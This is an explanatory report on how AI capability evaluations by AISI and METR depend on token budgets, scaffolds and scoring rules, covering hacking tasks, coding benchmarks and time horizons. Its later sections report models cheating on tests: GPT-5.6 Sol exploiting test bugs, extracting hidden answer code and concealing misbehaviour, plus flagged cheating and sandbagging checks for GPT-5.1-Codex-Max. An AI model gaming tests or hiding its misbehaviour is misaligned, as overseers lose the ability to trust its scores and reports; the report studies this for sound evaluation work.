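Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their private tasks, using models from before and during November 2025. The more recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

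Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. For the July post, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and plotted its token count against the time a skilled human would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI's illustration is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are only a rough guide because they rise faster than the fitted curve. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task.

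A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even 100 million tokens may be too few for some tasks. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

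Larger token budgets greatly lengthened the 80% time horizons that AISI calculated on its capture-the-flag tasks. For the best current model, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The budget grew twentyfold, but the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, AISI's curve would imply growth of at least twentyfold, so something else must also limit the models on long tasks, perhaps errors that more tokens don't fix.

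Large token budgets can make time horizons harder to measure. According to an AISI post quoted by METR, success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were so high that time horizons could not be calculated. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, the results provide little evidence of where it would start to fail, so the 14-hour figure is probably less certain than the 2-hour figure.

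The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. AISI had estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months, measured at 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten the earlier estimate to a doubling about every 2.9 months. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones in this study, so a forecast based on a small fixed budget would underestimate the rate of progress.

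It is less clear that this happens on all kinds of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where it began to succeed until its curve levelled off. Newer models clearly gained more on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but showed little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget grows over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A 60% correction would therefore be hard to justify for tasks other than hacking.

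McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of progress in newer models. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones, a single task. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four. These results are averages, and AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

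### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can use them all in one run, which researchers call serial spending, or divide them among ten runs, which they call parallel spending. A long run lets the agent find and correct its mistakes, while separate runs let it start afresh, which helps when an early mistake ruins the rest of a run.

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

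1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt (p = 5%), its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (k = 20) is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The formula holds for repeated runs of one task, but not for an average over many tasks. A model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but its score stays at 5% after 20 attempts. The benefit of extra attempts therefore depends on how much the model's results on the same task vary between runs.

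McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole cap with ten runs that shared it equally, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. With ten runs, the models' average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. It rose by 6.3 points on TerminalBench and by 2.8 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

On the first two benchmarks, the model only has to answer a question, so an attempt needs few tokens. On HealthBench, ten runs beat one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the total had to reach about 23 million, because the model has to explore the software first in each run. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

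The measured gain on HealthBench is probably too large. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, mostly on a scale from 0 to 1, and its errors relative to two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because grades were too high about as often as they were too low. That is true of an average, but here an answer passed if it scored above 0.38, and only one of ten runs had to pass. If the errors were normally distributed, an answer worth 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The errors actually clustered on particular questions, so their effect is smaller than this calculation suggests.

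The same grader was much more dependable on Humanity's Last Exam. In a sample, it accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so its mistakes can't explain the gain there and probably lowered the scores a little.

### Answers that a user could not pick out

The study counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct. If a model without feedback submits three different answers and only the second is right, the run succeeds, but a user who saw all three would still have to work out which to believe.

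When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and on some they fell by a lot. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

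Telling the model whether its answers are right can raise the score further. On Humanity's Last Exam, success rose by 25.2 points between the first submission and the best result with feedback, and by 9.3 points without it. The model learned only whether each answer was right, which let it keep looking after a wrong answer and stop after a correct one. Someone asking the same question in real life would not have the answer key. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Programmers can often run tests on new code, but seldom the exact tests that decide the benchmark score. The other three benchmarks showed no significant effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded.

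Parallel attempts have the same weakness. The 64% in the example above is the chance that at least one of the twenty answers is correct. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024), whom METR quotes, found that without an automatic check, common ways of choosing among samples stopped improving after several hundred samples. The weakness hardly matters in hacking, where success is visible. For a medical question, the score on the last submission without feedback is a better estimate of what a patient would get, and a score that credits a correct answer in any submission can be too high to serve as a lower bound.

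### What budget is realistic

One way to set a limit is to compare the price of a run with the cost of a person doing the same work. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) points out that agents are getting more expensive to run partly because they now take on larger tasks, so a high price isn't by itself a sign of waste. He adds that spending per task can grow only until AI becomes too expensive to be useful.

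AISI's budgets are modest by that standard. In the March tests, runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80. An expert charging $100 an hour, the rate in METR's example, would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours. METR's 2024 rule of spending twice the cost of human labour would allow $4,000, enough for about 50 runs at that cap.

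Since many runs fail, a fairer comparison uses the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $80 a run and a 20% success rate, each success costs $400. The agent would remain cheaper than the expert until its success rate fell below 4%. This calculation leaves out the time someone needs to check the results.

AISI suggests choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success, a measure Irregular has proposed. The cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again at very large budgets because the evaluator keeps paying for runs that went wrong much earlier.

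The rule is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it can miss successes that matter. Suppose a small budget costs $4 a run and succeeds 20% of the time, while a larger one costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. Each success costs $20 with the small budget and about $33 with the larger one, so the rule favours the small budget, even though a third of the successes need the larger one. A company choosing an agent for routine work may accept that. For a safety test, the relevant limit is what an attacker would pay, and a successful break-in can be worth far more than an expert's wages.

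Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* (2025) that the limit also depends on how much computing power the attacker has. Evaluators can cover several kinds of actor at once by publishing the whole curve, so readers can look up the score at whatever budget seems realistic. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this, as does the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown in his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. Brown also proposed updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

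Falling prices make any limit temporary. If the price per token fell by 90%, the $80 run would cost $8, and people who can't afford many attempts today could make ten for what one costs now. MIRI reports that the cost of running evaluations is also falling, which helps evaluators. But the largest useful budget is growing, so the cost of testing the newest model thoroughly may not fall.

AISI is working on a different kind of limit, the "minimum informative budget", which would be the smallest budget at which a model's reach has stopped rising. Failures beyond that point are more likely to reflect the model's ability. METR describes a similar practice of reporting the score where the curve flattens, and notes that there is no such point if the curve keeps rising. That would be a problem for all ten models in the capture-the-flag tests, which were still improving at 50 million tokens. Reach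 can also stop rising because the agent gives up or because the test has no harder tasks left, so evaluators would still have to read the failed runs.

### Gains beyond the compute used in training

Models may keep improving well past the largest budgets used in their training. Tillman (2026) calls this compute extrapolation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Developers train reasoning models by having them work through tasks. Tillman defines N as the compute per task below which 99% of all the training compute was spent, so that a single huge training task can't distort the figure. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps rising when it gets more than N for a task.

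He describes its strength with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain past N divided by the gain that the curve below N predicts. If that curve predicts a rise from 50% at N to 60% at ten times N, a model that reaches 55% has a slope of 0.5, and one that stays at 50% has a slope of zero.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had almost no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay. The timing fits what AISI and Irregular saw in models from November 2025. But developers may also have started training on longer tasks, which would raise N and let the models use larger budgets without any extrapolation. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because they don't know how much compute the developers used on each training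 task.

Either explanation gives evaluators reason to distrust token budgets set for older models. If performance always stopped rising at N, a developer would know how far to test, but with a high ceiling it may still be rising at the largest budget the developer can afford. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields where an agent can easily recognise small amounts of progress, such as mathematics and hacking. AISI likewise saw the strongest gains where agents can check their own work.

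### Saving on repeats

AISI has also looked for ways to spend less on each evaluation. Its August 2026 paper, *Optimal stopping*, introduced optstop, a free tool that checks during an evaluation whether more repeats are worth running. Evaluators usually fix the number of repeats in advance, even though some tasks give the same result every time and others vary a lot. After each batch of results, optstop estimates the range in which the model's true performance probably lies. It stops sampling when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. When estimated success is below 1%, it requires more data, because a single rare success can be the most important result in a safety test.

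AISI tested Optstop on public benchmarks, including MATH, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and WritingBench. The nine test settings combined three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Optstop cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% and left the score estimates essentially unchanged. The tests used 200 items with ten repeats each, so there were many runs that could be dropped. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task only five times per condition, and AISI expects smaller savings in designs this small.

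The tool does not shorten individual runs. It uses a feature of Inspect, AISI's testing software, that skips tasks or repeats, according to AISI's manual page *Early Stopping*. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones still needs all of them. Skipping two of five planned runs at 100 million tokens each would save 200 million tokens, but would often leave too little evidence. After three failures in three runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate still extends to 56%.

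AISI is trying to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones, which would make long runs cheaper to evaluate. A crude method is to extend the slope at the cap. In the earlier example, the score was 62.2% at 10 million tokens and the slope was about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so a straight line gives roughly 66% at 100 million. This method might work for an average over many tasks of different lengths, but it fails for the completion rate on a single long task. On The Last Ones, that rate was zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, so extending the line from those results would give zero at larger budgets too. Progress through the task's 32 steps would be a better basis for a forecast, provided that the later steps aren't much harder than the earlier ones.

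## METR's scaffold comparisons: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

AISI's researchers varied the token budget and kept the scaffold the same. METR has done the reverse, partly to answer a common objection. It measures most time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds, but many programmers run the same models in Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard to make good at software engineering. Critics argue that much of the progress programmers noticed in 2025 came from these products, so METR's chart must understate the best coding agents.

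In 2025, METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement from either. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a new comparison using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### How the four scaffolds work

ReAct runs a simple loop in which the model takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses its next action. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. This can prevent bad actions but uses more tokens per step.

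Codex is a loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start subagents (other model instances) to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimized these products for their own models. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, but has not tuned Triframe or ReAct to any one model family.

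### The February 2026 test

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary measurements suggested that, of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5. The researcher made small changes to Claude Code and Codex, such as telling the agent how many tokens it had left, and then looked for tasks on which either product did much worse than METR's scaffold. Some of those failures occurred because METR's scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. The researcher rescored these runs, which could only help the products, and checked all the runs for cheating.

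Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample imitates a new test by reusing results from the old one. METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the time horizons. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. On METR's older task set, for example, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) leaves open whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

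A scaffold is usually considered clearly better than another if it wins in at least 97.5% of bootstrap samples, and clearly worse if it wins in at most 2.5%. Claude Code's 50.7% against ReAct favours neither scaffold, and the 14.5% result favours Triframe but is inconclusive.

These results don't show that the scaffolds are equal. Suppose, for illustration, that chance typically shifts the ratio between two measured horizons by a factor of about 1.35. A 50.7% share of wins would then put the best estimate of the ratio near 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 1.8. Claude Code could be much worse or much better than ReAct and still produce this result. The real uncertainty is also large. To show that two scaffolds are equivalent, an evaluator has to choose a margin that would matter in practice and collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside it.

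METR set a budget of 8 million tokens per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The capability curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens to check whether the budget had limited performance. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not repeat the test for the other pairs. AISI saw large gains on hacking tasks, so a budget finding from one kind of task may not apply to another.

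The transcripts suggest why these heavily engineered products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report offering to do more work if asked, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a few queries to an unknown function, it spent most of them in an automated script that never printed the answers. A programmer watching the screen would have caught all of these mistakes. People mostly use the two products interactively, but METR's agents have to work alone.

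METR also cautions that its versions of the products were still rough, and that extra prompting against giving up early might have improved them moderately. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work much better in Codex, although the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large gain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update that introduced the newer task set, found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a doubling equals about four months of progress.

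The same update includes a smaller example of scaffold sensitivity. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, where o3's measured horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the newer tasks, o3 had almost the same horizon in both.

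### Looking for underestimates of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of how evaluators can test their own result. METR wanted to judge whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving independently of humans. An underestimate could have made that judgement wrong, so METR recalculated the model's time horizon in several ways.

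| Change to the test or analysis | 50% time horizon | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min | Fair estimate |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | Reasonable correction that leans high |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min | Diagnostic only |
| Both of these changes | 5 h 15 min | Diagnostic only |
| Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 h | Diagnostic only |
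| Best result by any agent on each task | About 10 h | Diagnostic only |

METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. Some were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Removing them makes sense, because no model could show its ability on a broken task. But METR calls the procedure highly biased because it looked only at failures and would have missed any task that was too easy. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%, so the faults had lowered both estimates without changing how they compared.

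METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14 of them, about 4% of all runs, as cheating and marked them as failures. Counting those 14 runs as failures gives a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, while counting them as successes gives 3 hours 50 minutes. The first figure may be too low, since an honest attempt might have succeeded in some of those runs, and the second is certainly too high. If the monitor missed nothing, the horizon of a model that didn't cheat would be somewhere between the two.

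The Codex result is weak evidence about the model's best performance, because a poor score in one scaffold doesn't cancel a better score in another. It does show that METR had not missed an easy gain from using OpenAI's own product. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic context compaction, which also seemed worse than its usual one. For technical reasons, METR could not run either scaffold on exactly the same tasks as its usual one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

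METR got the 10-hour figure by combining the results of many agents, taking the best result on each task, to see how long a time horizon the task set could measure. The figure is not a measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Taking the best result on each task rewards luck, as picking the best of several setups does, and the combined results may also include cheating. They still show that the tasks left room for a much higher score, so a ceiling in the test does not explain GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result of 2 hours 42 minutes.

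Other checks supported the same conclusion. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max received 32 million tokens per run, METR's largest budget until then, but made only modest gains beyond 5 million. Like GPT-5, the model and an earlier checkpoint failed at two software projects that would each take a person more than 20 hours, in all ten attempts. METR also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging. A monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, but METR still calls its evidence on sandbagging weak.

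Whether an underestimate matters depends on the conclusion drawn from the score. METR projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 and believed that most such projections would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the two dangers. If the projection rises in proportion to the current horizon, removing the faulty tasks brings it to about 17 hours. Using the horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes would bring it to about 26 hours, outside the range on which METR based its judgement. That horizon counts cheating as success, so it overstates the risk, but it shows that METR's conclusion had less room for error than the baseline score suggests.

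### What OpenAI vouched for

METR could not test everything it needed to know, so it asked OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR did not verify these statements but assumed in its assessment that they were true.

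The assurance about elicitation is the one most directly relevant to the score, but it covers only techniques that OpenAI already knew about and that have a drastic effect. A technique that raised the time horizon by half might not count as drastic, even though it would change the horizon more than removing the seven faulty tasks.

METR had little time to find such techniques itself. It got access to an early checkpoint on 4 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally repeat its tests. Two days later, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the published text. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The assurances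 are still useful because they commit OpenAI to specific factual claims that someone with more access could later check.

### Evidence that scaffolds matter more

METR's first broad study of the question suggests that the largest gains come from making a poor agent competent. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks after its initial training and 30% after OpenAI's further training. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant. Two popular public agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

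METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically raise a model's capability once it has been competently trained to act as an agent. However, METR spent only a day or two on the model without this training, lacked full access to fine-tune GPT-4, and left many obvious techniques untried. The models in the study are also now several generations old.

An analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. It used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold and records the cost of each run. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. After accounting for the benchmark and the cost of the run, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard.

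The comparison depends heavily on its baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model must write Python code for every action, even a web search. Most of the alternatives were specialist scaffolds built for a single benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a different baseline would change the results, and that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their tests. Their data show how much a badly matched scaffold can reduce performance, but not how much capability an evaluator with a good scaffold still fails to elicit.

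Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, got almost the opposite result on a repaired version of that coding benchmark. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who analysed average scores rather than single runs. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks or more in every scaffold, so a better scaffold had little room to improve their scores.

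On harder work outside programming, the gap can be much wider. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude runs that crashed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points.

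ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so the 28 points reflect both the tools and the structure of the loop. Opus 4.7 performed similarly with the two scaffolds that had identical tools. Starace had also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and a separate planning step may help more when a model can't plan at length by itself.

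These gaps do not always shrink as models improve. Starace predicted before running the experiment that they would, but the trend did not appear at the harder level, where Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), does list a narrower range of scores for stronger models. GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

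### Telling a better scaffold from a lucky run

Scores on public leaderboards also differ widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in METR's February test, scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in one scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, found differences of 20 points or more between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Claude Code placed fortieth there, with 58.0%, so a developer's own product isn't a reliable guide to a model's best score.

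Most such comparisons rest on a single run in each scaffold, and repeated runs of the same setup can differ by several points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between identical runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool). On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%.

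No scaffold led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models, was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The whole interval lies within 2 points of zero, which is evidence that any difference is small. METR's bootstrap shares did not provide this kind of evidence. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

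But an average can hide large effects in particular pairings of scaffold and model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen seems to come partly from how OpenCode handled responses that reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and nearly all the runs that ended this way failed. This would probably count as a spurious failure under METR's 2024 guidelines. Liu and Han mention a similar case in earlier work, where one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% after researchers connected it properly to the benchmark. Much of the apparent advantage of some scaffolds may come from not having such faults.

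Small tests can miss important differences. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point difference 80% of the time. METR's newer set has 228 tasks, but strong models nearly always solve the short ones, so those tasks can't show a difference between two scaffolds. METR's February test could have detected a very large advantage for the products, but probably not a moderate one.

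*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in three scaffold settings on AI research tasks, which are closer to METR's main concern. No model's best score from three runs changed by more than 0.035 between settings, but Kimi's average score rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own scaffold. An evaluator who reports only the best of several attempts can therefore miss a scaffold's effect on reliability.

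Scaffolds often change the cost more than the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold that Liu and Han tested cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and, according to Liu and Han, found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Under a fixed token budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens can score lower because it runs out sooner, so METR's extra test with 32 million tokens was worth running.

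### What remains of the objection

The critics can still argue that developers increasingly train models and scaffolds together. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code, which would give the pair an advantage no outside scaffold could match. METR's best evidence against a large effect is that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from OpenAI's Codex line of models, did worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold. That is one preliminary result on a slightly different set of tasks, for a model that is now a year old.

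Critics also point out that skilled programmers get more from these products than any automated test can show. They choose among several models, prepare their code for agents to work on, and step in when something goes wrong. METR replies that its time horizons measure agents working without human input, so it isn't surprising that products built for interactive use have no advantage. This is a good defence of the measurement, but it limits the conclusions that can be drawn from it. An attacker or an AI researcher can supervise an agent as easily as any programmer can, so a time horizon for unsupervised work may understate what a person and an agent could do together.

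METR expects to keep comparing scaffolds as new models come out. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators who want to measure a system's maximum capability run several scaffolds and take the best. The evaluator should choose the scaffold on the development set to avoid rewarding luck. Starace argues that testing even one alternative scaffold is enough to show whether a score is fragile. Liu and Han would also rerun the original scaffold, so that evaluators don't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the scaffold.

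## GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude Mythos models: when a high score cannot be credited

An evaluator can pick a good scaffold, allow plenty of tokens and still end up without a usable score. This happened to METR in two ways in mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that METR had too few failures to estimate the limit of their ability.

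### Three time horizons for one model

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and gave it updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its text. METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

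METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run in ReAct.

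METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also calculated Sol's time horizon under two other rules. The second column of the table applies each rule to ten invented runs, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three in which the model cheated.

| Detected cheating counts as | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
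| Nothing (runs discarded) | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by about 42%, but it multiplied Sol's by about 24. This is probably because Sol cheated on the tasks that most affected the estimate. When METR discarded the cheated runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so Sol must have cheated in every usable run of those tasks.

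The long tasks matter so much because of how the horizon follows from the fitted curve. The formula for the curve, solved for the horizon h, is

h = t · (P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

where P is the success rate on tasks of length t and β is the slope. Suppose that success falls slowly with length, with a slope of 0.5, and that a model solves 45% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is then about 11 hours. If it solves 80% of them, its horizon is 256 hours. Rescoring about a third of the runs on long tasks is enough to move the estimate from one figure to the other. In a real fit the slope would change as well, but the example shows why the scoring rule for a few tasks can outweigh everything else in the test.

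### Which rule to use

Scoring a cheated run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If Sol finds the expected answer in hidden source code, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have written the program. The run does show that the model can find and use a leak in a system that was supposed to be closed to it. That skill matters a lot in a test of hacking ability, or to anyone who wants to know whether a model could get around its overseers. An evaluator should record it separately as a security finding, since including it in a software engineering score hides the finding and makes the score harder to interpret.

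Scoring the run as a failure has the opposite fault, since Sol might have solved the task honestly. On the tasks where METR had only cheated runs, the zeros fill a gap in the data with the lowest possible value, because there was no honest attempt to score.

Discarding the runs assumes that cheating is unrelated to how hard the model finds the task. If Sol mostly cheats when it is stuck, the discarded runs are ones it would have failed, and the 71-hour figure is too high. If it cheats whenever it notices an opening, on easy and hard tasks alike, discarding the runs introduces less error. The reasoning in the transcripts could help distinguish these cases by showing whether Sol tried an honest solution and gave up before cheating, or went straight for the hidden tests.

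Only the first rule can produce a lower bound. That bound is the bottom of the interval, 5 hours, and it holds only if METR caught nearly all the cheating. METR saw Sol conceal misbehaviour, so some cheated runs may have been counted as honest successes. A bound of 5 hours is also too low to be very useful for a leading model in mid-2026, because METR had measured nearly as much for Claude Opus 4.5 the year before.

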